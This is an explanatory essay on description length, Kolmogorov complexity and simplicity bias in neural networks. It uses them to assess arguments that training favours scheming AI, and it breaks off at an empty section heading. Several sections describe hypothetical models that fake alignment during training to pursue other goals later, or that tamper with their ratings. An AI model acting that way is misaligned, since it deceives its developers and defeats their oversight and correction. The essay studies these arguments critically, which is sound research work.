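# Testing description-length arguments about neural network inductive biases

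## Description length and what it says about learning

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify an object, such as a function, a dataset or a trained neural network, in a given code. A code is an agreed set of rules for writing such objects as strings of 0s and 1s and reading them back. Statisticians use description length to define simplicity precisely, calling an object simple, relative to a code, if its string in that code is short. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen built a method of inference on this idea, the minimum description length (MDL) principle. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) summarise it as the view that the shortest description of some data gives the best explanation of them. The idea has since entered the debate about AI risk, where some people argue that training favours goals with short descriptions.

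### Why the data leave the function open

A neural network computes a function from inputs to outputs that depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error on a few training examples. The training examples specify what the function should output only for the inputs they contain.

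*Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the textbook example. A physicist measures the force needed to pull objects of different weights over a rough surface. A wiggly curve passes through every measured point, and a straight line passes close to all of them. If either is the truth, the other will predict badly between the points. Choosing between the candidates is still a problem when both fit perfectly. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011), a man walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. He expects 4 next, but if the street followed the prime numbers, the next house would be 5.

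David Wolpert turned this into a theorem in 1996, one of several called "no free lunch". *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) restates it as saying that every learner scores 50% on unseen cases, averaged over all possible yes/no problems. This is because each labelling that makes a guess about an unseen case right can be paired with one that agrees on all the training examples but makes the same guess wrong.

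A learner that beats chance therefore has an inductive bias, meaning that its training process prefers some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. This bias was often easy to see in older methods, such as fitting a straight line to data, but it is harder to find in large networks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave the images in a standard dataset random labels. Common networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, yet the same networks did well on new images when trained on the true labels. A network flexible enough to memorize random labels could also fit the true labels with a function that fails on new images, so good fit to the training data cannot explain why these networks generalize. According to many proposed explanations, training prefers simple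 functions, which raises the question of how to measure simplicity.

### The two-part code

In the oldest form of MDL, the statistician chooses the hypothesis H, here a model, that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H). L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe H, and L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to describe the data D to someone who already has H. Grünwald uses this notation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*.

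The data term is the cross-entropy loss that machine-learning engineers already compute, summed over the examples and measured in bits. If a model gives probability p to the correct label of an example, a code built from the model can encode that label in −log₂ p bits, which is one bit if p is 1/2, three bits if p is 1/8, and almost nothing if p is close to 1. The Kraft inequality guarantees that such a code exists. If no codeword is the beginning of another, a codeword of length L uses up a share 2^−L of all possible strings (the word "01" rules out every other string that starts with 01, a quarter of them). A set of lengths is possible exactly when these shares add up to no more than 1. When the lengths are −log₂ p, the shares are the probabilities themselves, which never add up to more than 1. Lengths have to be whole numbers, but arithmetic coding encodes all the labels together and wastes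 at most about two bits in total.

SGD trains a classifier or a language model by lowering cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Multiplying this loss by the number of examples and converting from natural logarithms to base 2 gives the length in bits of the training labels when they are encoded using the model's probabilities. Ordinary training therefore shortens L(D|H) directly, but it has no explicit term for L(H).

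This example uses invented numbers to show what the model term adds. A lookup table stores 1,000 random-looking yes/no labels at one bit each, for a total of 1,000 bits. A rule that takes 60 bits to write down predicts the same labels but is wrong on 5% of them. The receiver gives probability 0.95 to the rule's answer each time. The 950 labels that agree with the rule then take 0.074 bits each, about 70 bits together, and the 50 exceptions take 4.32 bits each, about 216 together. The data term is therefore 286 bits, and the whole description is 60 + 286 = 346 bits. A perfect rule would give a shorter description only if it needed fewer than 346 bits to write down.

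The labels in the illustration looked random but were not. There are 2^1000 ways to label the cases and fewer than 2^347 strings of at most 346 bits, so labels chosen by coin flips would have a description this short with probability below 2^−653. This bound holds only if the code was chosen before anyone saw the labels, because a code designed afterwards can give any dataset a short description.

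*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) reports actual description-length totals. Small recurrent networks had to predict strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The team started a search by mutation and selection from a network known to be exactly right, and varied the penalty added to the data term. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares.

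| Penalty in the search | Model bits | Training-data bits | Total | Excess over optimum on test strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (correct network, before the search) | 139 | 1,532 | 1,671 | 0.0% |
| MDL | 139 | 1,529 | 1,668 | 0.1% |
| L1 | 460 | 1,498 | 1,958 | 0.2% |
| L2 | 600 | 1,515 | 2,115 | 11.4% |
| none, apart from a cap on size | 430 | 1,488 | 1,918 | 13.0% |

The last three networks encoded the training data in 17 to 44 fewer bits than the correct network, but the networks themselves took 291 to 461 more bits to describe. They had memorized chance features of the sample. Total length tracks test performance only roughly, though, since the L1 network has a longer total than the one without a penalty and did far better on the test strings.

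The weakness of a two-part code is that L(H) depends on how the hypothesis is encoded. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another. Abudy and colleagues wrote each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) takes fewer bits than the smaller number 0.02234 (1,117/50,000). Other reasonable encodings would give different totals. Some codes don't have two parts. Prequential code length, for example, adds up the bits needed to encode each new example using the predictions of a model trained on the earlier ones.

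### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

One way to look for a less arbitrary code is to use a programming language, the most general code available. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In Grünwald's example, a one-line loop prints a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001. For a sequence of 10,000 coin tosses, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. No program can compute K for every string. Any program that outputs x gives an upper bound on K(x), but there is no general way to show that a shorter one does not exist.

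K still depends on the language, but only up to a constant. This is the invariance theorem, and *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) proves it in a few lines. Let A and U be two languages, and write an interpreter for A in U. Putting the interpreter in front of any program in A turns it into a program in U, so for every string, K in U is at most K in A plus the interpreter's length. A second interpreter gives the same kind of bound in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than a fixed number of bits. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, rather than tens of thousands, and thought this good enough to speak of the complexity of the text of *War and Peace*.

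An error of hundreds of bits is small for a novel but very large for a comparison between two short candidates. Suppose rule A takes 60 bits and rule B takes 65 in one language, and the constant is 200 bits. The theorem is then consistent with a second language in which A takes 200 bits and B takes 30. Adding a short command that means "apply rule B" to an ordinary language is enough to reverse a gap of five bits. More generally, Sterkenburg (2026) states in *Solomonoff induction* that the complexities two machines assign to a given sequence can differ by any amount.

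More data can reduce the constant's influence only when the hypotheses predict the data differently. If two candidates agree on every training example, L(D|H) is the same for both however many examples arrive, so the comparison depends on L(H) alone, and L(H) depends on the language. This limits the usual reply that the constant stops mattering as data accumulate, even though *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) grants that priors built on different machines converge with more data.

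### From code length to probability

The Kraft inequality also turns code lengths into probabilities. If each hypothesis gets the weight 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, the weights add up to at most 1, so they can serve as a prior (probabilities assigned before seeing any data). Each extra bit halves the prior. A hypothesis five bits longer than its rival starts at odds of 1 to 32, and one ten bits longer starts at 1 to 1,024.

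Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, 2^−L(H), by the probability the hypothesis gives the data, 2^−L(D|H). The product is 2^−(L(H) + L(D|H)), so the hypothesis with the shortest two-part description also has the highest posterior probability. If the length is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the prior is 2^−K, which is the core of the theory of prediction Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

Each extra bit of description length halves the prior probability of a single hypothesis. Together, 32 different hypotheses of 65 bits have the same prior probability as one hypothesis of 60 bits, so if many long programs produce the same behaviour, that behaviour may be more likely than the length of any one program suggests.

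Conversely, any prior P defines a code with lengths −log₂ P. As Sterkenburg stresses in the chapter, "compressible" is therefore relative to a code, just as "probable" is relative to a distribution. Disagreeing about which language is right thus amounts to disagreeing about which prior is right. In the illustration, the first language favours rule A over rule B by 32 to 1, while the second favours B by 2^170 to 1.

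### Three claims about short models

Arguments from simplicity often conflate three claims: that models with short descriptions generalize better, that training finds such models, and that such models are more probable by definition. Each claim needs different support, and one can be true while another is false.

Classical learning theory proves that training error is a good guide to error on new data when the learner chooses from a class of functions with low capacity, meaning roughly that the class cannot fit arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this result is about classes, and they know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual model to generalization. A learner that chooses from 1,000 very complicated functions gets the same guarantee as one that chooses from 1,000 short ones, as long as the list is fixed before seeing the data. A code that simply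 numbers the list describes each complicated function in ten bits. There are bounds for individual compressed networks, but they are tight only if models that fit the data happen to be short in a code chosen beforehand, which is an assumption about the task.

It is often fair to assume that the truth is simple. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of two image collections, and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, to well below the length of a plain list. Sterkenburg (2026) defends a preference for simplicity without this assumption, arguing in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that a learner should trade some fit for a simpler class to keep the classical guarantees. This is advice about method, and it does not imply that the shorter of two perfectly fitting models is the right one.

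Whether training finds short models is an empirical question about SGD, the network's architecture and the task. It might find them even when the true rule is long and the short model is wrong. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) shows that in looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with limited-precision weights, the smallest total weight size needed to compute a function grows in step with K/log₂ K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. Because engineers routinely penalize large weights, this gives some reason to expect training to find short programs. But the link to the 2^−K prior holds only at the global optimum of the training objective, and the theorem doesn't show that SGD reaches it.

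Abudy and colleagues report a contrary result. They started gradient descent at the weights of networks that solved their task perfectly, with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or none, and each time it moved away from the perfect solution. Part of the increase in model bits may come from their encoding of the weights, in which a tiny change can turn a short fraction into a long one. But predictions on the test strings also got worse, and that measurement does not depend on how the weights are encoded. The networks were tiny and the languages artificial, so the experiment is best read as a counterexample showing that gradient descent can move away from a short solution even when it starts at one.

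The claim that short models are more probable by definition only restates the 2^−L prior. It is true in every code, and no observation of a network could refute it. To support a claim about training, one would have to show that how often SGD produces a model follows 2^−L in a code stated in advance. If the code were chosen to fit those frequencies, the match would be guaranteed and would not be evidence about training.

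This matters for AI goals because two goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards. For example, developers might use ratings to train an assistant to help its users. A system whose goal is to help and a system whose goal is high ratings may give identical answers in every training episode, then behave differently once they can tamper with the ratings. The training data takes the same number of bits to encode under either goal, so which goal the system learns depends on the inductive bias. Some arguments about scheming, in which a system behaves well in training in order to gain power later for another goal, combine this point with the claim that the unwanted goal has the shorter description.

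## Turning an argument about AI goals into a testable claim

Much of the debate about short goals and scheming goes back to *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022). Hubinger assumes that developers will eventually train models in environments so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what the developers want. This would rule out models that have misunderstood the task, such as an agent that runs to the right of the screen because the coin it should collect has always been there. But a model that fully understands the developers' aim could still have a different one and pretend to share theirs. Such a model would behave like an aligned one throughout training, so Hubinger uses the inductive bias of training to judge which of the two is more likely to result.

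### Only the goal differs

Hubinger compares three kinds of model, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it says. Blaise Pascal has other interests, but follows it to stay out of hell. Similarly, a model might have the specified goal written directly into it. It might instead contain a pointer, which is an instruction to use its knowledge of the world to work out what the developers want and pursue that. Or it might be scheming, meaning that it has an unrelated long-term goal and behaves well in order to survive training.

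The talk treats high and low path dependence separately. If path dependence is high, the outcome turns on which changes SGD can make most easily along the way, and Hubinger sets description length aside. It comes in when path dependence is low and the final model depends mainly on properties of the solution. For that case, Hubinger treats the description length of a model as a sum:

L(model) = L(world model) + L(optimization procedure) + L(goal)

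The world model is the stored knowledge of how the world works, and the optimization procedure is the machinery that finds actions to achieve a goal. Every model that does well in a demanding environment needs both, and Hubinger assumes that they take about the same number of bits in every case. Subtracting one model's length from another's then cancels them:

L(aligned model) − L(scheming model) = L(aligned goal) − L(scheming goal)

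A model that has the specified goal written into it must contain the goal's whole description. A pointer to the goal is shorter, but it still has to pick out the right thing every time. A schemer needs only the shortest possible long-term goal, perhaps one about paperclips, stamps or gold coins. Making the developers' aim more complicated lengthens the aligned models but not the schemer, so Hubinger expects a bias toward short descriptions to favor scheming once the aim is complicated enough.

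Hubinger says that alignment researchers are probably some number of bits "underwater", but does not estimate how many. A modest fix, such as combining several models, might close a gap of ten bits, while closing a gap of 10,000 bits could mean rebuilding the training process.

The gap may not exist. In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk pointed out that a schemer has to represent the specified goal to fake pursuing it. Its world model must therefore contain the full specification and a way to refer to it. An aligned model with the same world model can use that reference as its goal, so its goal may take no longer to describe than the schemer's.

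The cancellation may fail too. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to reason about why good behaviour is useful to it and when to stop behaving well, and that this reasoning might need parameters of its own. Describing this extra machinery would then use up the bits saved by the schemer's simpler goal. Carlsmith also doubts that the specified goal has to be long. It might be as simple as getting gold coins, and Hubinger and co-authors have elsewhere rated the goal of predicting the next word about as simple as the simplest long-term goals.

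### Counting goals and counting steps

Hubinger also makes the case by counting. There is only one way to have exactly God's values, several ways to defer to the Bible, and a great many ways to be Pascal, who can care about anything. Carlsmith turns this into an argument about SGD. Schemers can get high reward with a very wide range of goals, while non-schemers need fairly specific ones. So there are more high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers and, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

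Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, the "hazy" counting argument. If there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, and nobody has explained why training would avoid them, then the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith later compared this to guessing where Bob ate on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should take seriously the possibility that he ate at a Chinese restaurant, and should change the guess on learning that he loves Mexican food.

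A large class of goals can be probable even if none of them has a short description, and Carlsmith warns against confusing the probability of the class with the simplicity of its members. If a prior puts most of its probability on schemers, then under that prior SGD probably selects a schemer, but it doesn't follow that any particular schemer runs a shorter algorithm than the aligned model it is compared with.

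The amount of computation each model needs gives a reason to expect the opposite result. A schemer whose goal is gold coins has to work out that serving the developers for now will help it get them, while an aligned model can start on the task directly. This extra reasoning takes time when the model runs, but it doesn't necessarily make the stored program longer. A training process that favoured fast algorithms would therefore disfavour scheming. Among the arguments that compare finished models, this is the main one against schemers that Carlsmith knows of.

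Hubinger doubts that a preference for speed will help, because developers who imposed it would get worse models. Hubinger's evidence is a double-descent curve from language models trained to translate. In double descent, error on new data falls as models grow, rises to a peak and then falls again. The peak came at the smallest models that could fit the training data, and Hubinger treats the smallest model as the one that computes least. But the number of parameters limits both how long a description a network can store and how much it can compute. The same curve could therefore be evidence against a preference for small networks, which is close to one meaning of simplicity.

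### What "simple" could mean

Carlsmith separates three meanings of simplicity. Hubinger means the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that the weights implement, which Carlsmith calls re-writing simplicity. To measure it, one would work out what the network computes, write that as a program in a language such as Python, and count the bits. The result depends on the language, and the invariance theorem gives little help when the candidate programs are short. The method also assumes that someone can describe the algorithm more abstractly than by copying out the weights.

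Parameter simplicity depends on how many parameters the network uses to implement an algorithm, so the algorithm doesn't have to be translated into another language. SGD could select for this kind of simplicity because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work that earns reward. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling reason to expect SGD to select for simplicity, but leaves open how to count the parameters an algorithm uses.

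Carlsmith uses "trivial simplicity" to mean calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable. If one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer and half the townspeople are men, "the murderer is a man" takes one bit of evidence to establish, and "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes several more. An argument that relies on this sense of simplicity provides no information about training.

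An algorithm can be simple by re-writing simplicity but not by parameter simplicity. A loop that repeats one step a thousand times is a short Python program, but a network that passes its input once through a series of separate layers may need new parameters for every repetition.

Evidence of a simplicity bias may also not carry over to goals. Some experiments suggest that randomly initialized networks favour simple functions, and one explanation for why this bias works is that patterns in the world tend to be simple. Carlsmith points out that this explanation fits beliefs better than goals. A learner that prefers simple patterns will often predict the world more accurately, but there is no true goal for a simple goal to match.

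### A million parameters or fifty

How much could a schemer save? Carlsmith starts from a model such as GPT-4, assumed to have about a trillion parameters, which evidently represents concepts like honesty. Suppose that at most 1% of the parameters go to concepts of that complexity, and that the model knows at least 10,000 of them. Then each concept takes at most about

0.01 × 10^12 / 10^4 = 10^6 parameters.

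A schemer whose own goal took a single parameter would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network. This estimate assumes that each concept has its own parameters. If concepts share them, honesty might use more than a million, but removing it would free fewer than it uses.

Any competent schemer has to represent honesty in order to fake it. The relevant length is that of the goal given the world model, meaning the extra bits needed to make the model pursue something it already represents. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi is plausibly the more complex concept, but for a mind that already has both, it isn't clear that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

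A gap could remain if some concepts are easier to point to than others. Carlsmith imagines that the world model stores its concepts in a numbered database, and that a goal is an instruction to pursue the item with a given number. Suppose the specified goal is item 12,634, which takes 14 binary digits to write. If any of the first hundred items would motivate scheming, a schemer can point to it with seven digits or fewer. This saves at least seven bits because the schemer's goal has a lower number, even if it is not a simpler idea. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to make a simplicity argument for scheming, provided the database is not taken too literally.

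To bound the saving, Carlsmith supposes that the world model contains 2^50 concepts, about 10^15. Each concept can have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the simplest non-scheming goal that earns full reward has a pointer of average length, and each parameter stores one bit, then a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one 20-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the differences may be quite small.

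Fifty bits is generous in some ways. The schemer would save the full 50 only if its own pointer took no bits, and it would save nothing if every pointer were 50 bits long. A world model with a million concepts would need only 20 bits to point to each one. But the bound applies to the average pointer length, so an individual goal's pointer could be longer.

### What the fifty bits hide

Fifty parameters out of a trillion are negligible if simplicity matters only because spare parameters can be used for something else. Under a literal 2^−L prior, though, an advantage of 50 bits multiplies the odds by 2^50, or about 10^15. Even the seven bits from the numbered database would multiply them by 128. The size of the network doesn't matter here, because the odds depend on the difference between the two lengths, not on its share of the total.

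The conclusion therefore depends on how simplicity affects which model SGD selects. Two people who agree on every description length in the argument could still disagree about the odds by a factor of 10^15. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to mean that SGD selects a model with probability proportional to its simplicity, but Carlsmith explicitly does not assume this.

Suppose training selects among equally good solutions with probability proportional to 2^−βL, where L is description length and β measures how strongly training responds to it. This puts the two views on one scale, where β = 1 gives the literal prior and β = 0 means length makes no difference.

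| β | Odds from a 7-bit advantage | Odds from a 50-bit advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 to 1 | about 10^15 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

Real training may not follow any such formula, but the table shows why a measured difference in length is hard to interpret without an estimate of how strongly length affects training.

A difference in performance can cancel the advantage just as easily. In a two-part code, 50 bits saved on the model count the same as 50 bits saved on the data. Spread over a trillion training tokens (the word fragments that language models process), 50 bits come to 5 × 10^−11 bits per token. If scheming made a model's predictions worse by more than that on average, perhaps because planning a deception used up computation that the task needed, the longer aligned model would have the shorter total code. An argument that rests on a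 50-bit difference therefore requires schemers to match the performance of aligned models almost exactly.

Carlsmith points out that strong selection for short goals would also have an odd consequence. Suppose the shortest long-term goal, given a detailed world model, happened to be maximizing hydrogen. If SGD selects strongly for short goals and the path training takes doesn't affect the outcome, we should expect a schemer with that goal, even if all its training involved gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and schemers are usually described as having goals with some connection to training. Salience in training might make such goals shorter, but it would also shorten the aligned model's goal, since the specified goal is especially salient.

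### Would the same counting predict overfitting?

The best-known attack on the counting argument is a parody of it. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) observe that a network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on that data. There are therefore "more" overfitting networks, so by the same reasoning SGD should produce one.

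Their example is a network that other researchers trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions. The network generalized from a training set of 992 problems, although 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit that set perfectly. The fraction of those functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute.

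Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on other data. These networks were near-perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing gives 50%. Many of them were close in parameter space to the network that ordinary SGD found, which scored 98.5%.

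Belrose and Pope trace the fault to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. They make the same objection to the hazy version. They object to simplicity arguments on the grounds that a short description implies a high probability only if the language gives short codes to likely hypotheses, in which case "simple" just means "likely", as in Carlsmith's trivial simplicity. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

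Carlsmith replied that one wrong guess made in ignorance does not discredit the next. If we guess that Bob went to the cinema because his city is full of cinemas, and he went golfing instead, we learn little about whether he eats at Chinese restaurants. Evidence that SGD avoids overfitting would count against scheming only if whatever makes SGD avoid overfitting also works against schemers. The obvious candidate for that cause is a bias towards simplicity, which might favour schemers.

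Hubinger replied under the essay that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of functions. If a computer reads its program from an endless string of random bits and stops when the program is complete, then a program of n bits has probability 2^−n, as with codewords, and the bits after it can take any value.

Suppose a rule that generalizes takes n bits, while a memorizing program takes 2n bits for its core logic and m more to set its answers on unseen inputs. Each complete memorizer has probability 2^−(2n + m), and there are 2^m of them, so their total probability is 2^−2n. The rule has probability 2^−n, which is 2^n times that total. Belrose and Pope count the memorizers' free bits, but the rule leaves even more bits free.

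Hubinger treats goals the same way. Let a be the length of the simplest aligned goal, l the number of bits needed to make a goal long-term, and b the number needed to fill in the rest of a particular long-term goal. Suppose l < a < l + b, so the aligned goal is shorter than any complete scheming goal. Because any filling of the last b bits gives a scheming goal, the schemers together have probability 2^−l, which is higher than the aligned goal's 2^−a. With invented lengths of a = 30, l = 20 and b = 25, each schemer is 2^15 times less probable than the aligned model, but there are 2^25 schemers, so together they are 2^10 (about a thousand) times more probable.

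This answers the parody, but the conclusion about scheming depends on l being smaller than a, which Hubinger acknowledged is disputable. The calculation also allows for only one aligned goal. Another participant pointed out that many short-term goals might track reward closely enough to do well in training, and that each would make a non-scheming model more likely. Hubinger agreed that this complicates the model.

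The reply also means that a test would have to compare the total probability of schemers with that of aligned models. In this version of the argument, every individual schemer has a longer description than the aligned model, so comparing the description lengths of one network of each kind would give the wrong answer.

Belrose saw no reason why any of this should transfer to neural networks. Deep learning adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time engineers have already fixed, rather than searching over programs of varying length. Belrose also argued that weighting programs by 2^−L is not neutral, because it makes a strong assumption that short programs are more likely. Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from treating each new bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the formalism was meant to catch mistakes in reasoning, though its assumptions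 could still be wrong. Hubinger was happy to count over the parameter space of real networks instead, but thought nobody understood it well enough yet.

Neither side thinks that counting functions predicts what SGD will find. Belrose would weight parameter settings by the distribution from which engineers draw a network's initial parameters, which researchers can sample. Description length can still matter when a network's size is fixed. In an imaginary network with 1,000 one-bit parameters, for example, a rule that fixes 60 of them and leaves 940 free occupies 2^−60 of all the settings, the same share that a 60-bit program has among random strings. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks leave parameters free in this way, and whether SGD finds functions in proportion to the share of parameter space they occupy.

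The counting argument has stayed in circulation. In a restatement from May 2026, goals compatible with human survival make up a tiny part of a vast space of possible goals, so we should expect a superintelligent AI to end up with a goal outside that part unless we have a good reason to think that training selects for it. The restatement came with a warning drawn from Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "A random chord" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how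 to draw it, and the same is true of "a random goal".

A defender replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any procedure for sampling goals, unless someone built very specific information into it. But this reply counts procedures, so it faces the same objection. How common something is among the possibilities is weak evidence of how often a particular selection process will find it. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the genomes that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs readily.

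### Four premises to test

To get from description lengths to a forecast of scheming, one needs four premises. Each can fail while the others hold.

1. Training favours short solutions. Among solutions that fit the training data equally well, SGD has to find the ones that are shorter, in a code fixed beforehand, more often. A useful test would also estimate how strong the preference is, since the difference between a β of 1 and a β of 0.01 is enough to reverse the practical conclusion.

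2. The measure used is the one that training favours. A result about the length of Python code, the number of parameters in use or the size of a compressed network supports the argument only if SGD responds to that quantity or to something that tracks it closely. The informative cases are those where two measures disagree about which solution is simpler, because there the outcome of training can show which of them predicts better.

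3. The misaligned goal is shorter in that measure, given the world model. The comparison should leave out concepts that both models need anyway, and include whatever extra machinery scheming requires. It also has to be clear whether the claim concerns one scheming goal or the whole class, because in Hubinger's reply to Belrose and Pope the class wins even though each of its members is longer than the aligned goal.

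4. The difference outweighs reward and path dependence. Fifty bits may be decisive if training follows the literal prior and both models perform identically, but a tiny difference in performance could cancel them. The route that training takes could also matter more than the length of the solution. Hubinger has a separate argument for that case. Early in training a model picks up proxy goals, which merely correlate with the specified goal, and making one of them long-term may be the easiest change by which SGD can improve the model's behaviour. That argument does not depend on scheming goals being short, so it would survive even if experiments refuted the other three premises.

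## Testing whether training favours simple functions

The first of the four premises is that SGD finds short solutions more often than longer ones that fit the training data equally well. The most direct test uses a task so small that researchers can name every function a network might learn and give each one a complexity score. Learning a Boolean function, which takes a few yes/no inputs and returns a yes/no output, is a small enough task.

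### Counting functions in random networks

Seven yes/no inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations. Listing a function's one-bit output for each combination, in a fixed order, gives a string of 128 bits. There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3 × 10^38.

Researchers usually score complexity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads the string from left to right and adds a dictionary entry for each new pattern. A larger dictionary means a more complex function. "Always answer no" gives 128 zeros and a tiny dictionary, while a string of coin flips needs a large one. The score also depends on the order of the input combinations. In the standard order, a function that copies its first input gives 64 zeros and then 64 ones, but shuffling the combinations would make its string look random. The order is therefore part of the encoding, and the researcher has to fix it before looking at any network.

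The next step is to draw a network's weights at random, run all 128 input combinations through the network and record the string of outputs. After millions of draws, the share of networks that compute a function f estimates P(f), the prior probability of f before training. If random networks favour simple functions, a plot of P(f) against complexity slopes downwards.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) sampled up to ten billion networks with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each. A ReLU neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Some functions came up repeatedly, and all the frequent ones had low complexity scores. If all functions were equally likely, the networks would almost certainly have computed different functions from one another. The results were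 similar with other complexity scores, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function.

The frequencies followed Zipf's law, and the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common function would appear in about one network out of 89. The team also estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but they got that figure by extending the curve far beyond the functions they could observe.

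*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) suggests an intuitive reason for the bias. Complex functions typically put more conditions on the weights than simple ones do, and each extra condition shrinks the region of parameter space that satisfies them all.

### Why the frequency should fall exponentially

By Levin's coding theorem, a universal computer that runs random bits as its program outputs a string x with probability at least 2^−K(x) and at most a constant times that. A neural network is not a universal computer, since it cannot run arbitrary programs. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker result that covers any computable map from inputs to outputs. For a neural network, the map's inputs are the weight settings and its outputs are the functions the network computes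 with those settings.

Someone who has the map can run every input through it and list each output x with its probability P(x). A standard code then gives x a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits. The codeword, together with fixed instructions for rebuilding the list, is a complete description of x. The shortest description of x given the map can't be longer than this one, so

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | map) + constant).

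If the map itself has a short description, K(x | map) is close to K(x). Since nobody can compute K, Dingle and colleagues replace it with a compression score K̃ and let two constants, a and b, absorb the differences:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

The map must also be nonlinear and have many more inputs than outputs. It must not produce many strings like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but a compression algorithm cannot shorten.

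The derivation shows that high probability implies a short description, but not the converse, so it gives only an upper bound on probability. Levin's theorem also has a lower bound, because on a universal computer any short program for x is itself a likely input. A short Python program for a function is not an input to a neural network, and we can't infer from it what share of the weight settings compute that function.

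Simple outputs can therefore be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) compares two shapes into which an RNA molecule of 15 letters can fold. Both are symmetrical and have a complexity score of 21.4, but random sequences fold into one about 560 times more often than the other. The rarer shape needs several isolated bonds, which RNA seldom forms. The paper also shows that all outputs at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1), which is 1 in 512 for ten bits. There may be many rare simple outputs, but random sampling will seldom produce one.

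Parity is a similar case for neural networks. The parity of k inputs is "yes" if an odd number of them are "yes", and one line of code can compute it. According to the review of earlier work in *Sometimes less is more* (2026), parity is hard for networks to learn because they cannot build it up from correlations that involve fewer inputs. Shoshani and Shamir proved in 2025 that networks with one hidden layer fail on parities, and that the failure gets exponentially worse as k grows.

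Parity has a long description under another measure. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), studies a simplified network whose possible forms correspond one to one with expressions like "(A and B) or (C and not D)". Random networks of this kind exponentially favour functions with short expressions, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, strengthens the preference. The parity of seven inputs needs 64 bracketed terms, one for each combination with an odd number of yeses, and no seven-input function needs more. The length of this expression predicts the difficulty of parity much better than the length of a Python program does. A goal that is short in English or Python might likewise be one that few weight settings produce.

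### Weakening the bias on purpose

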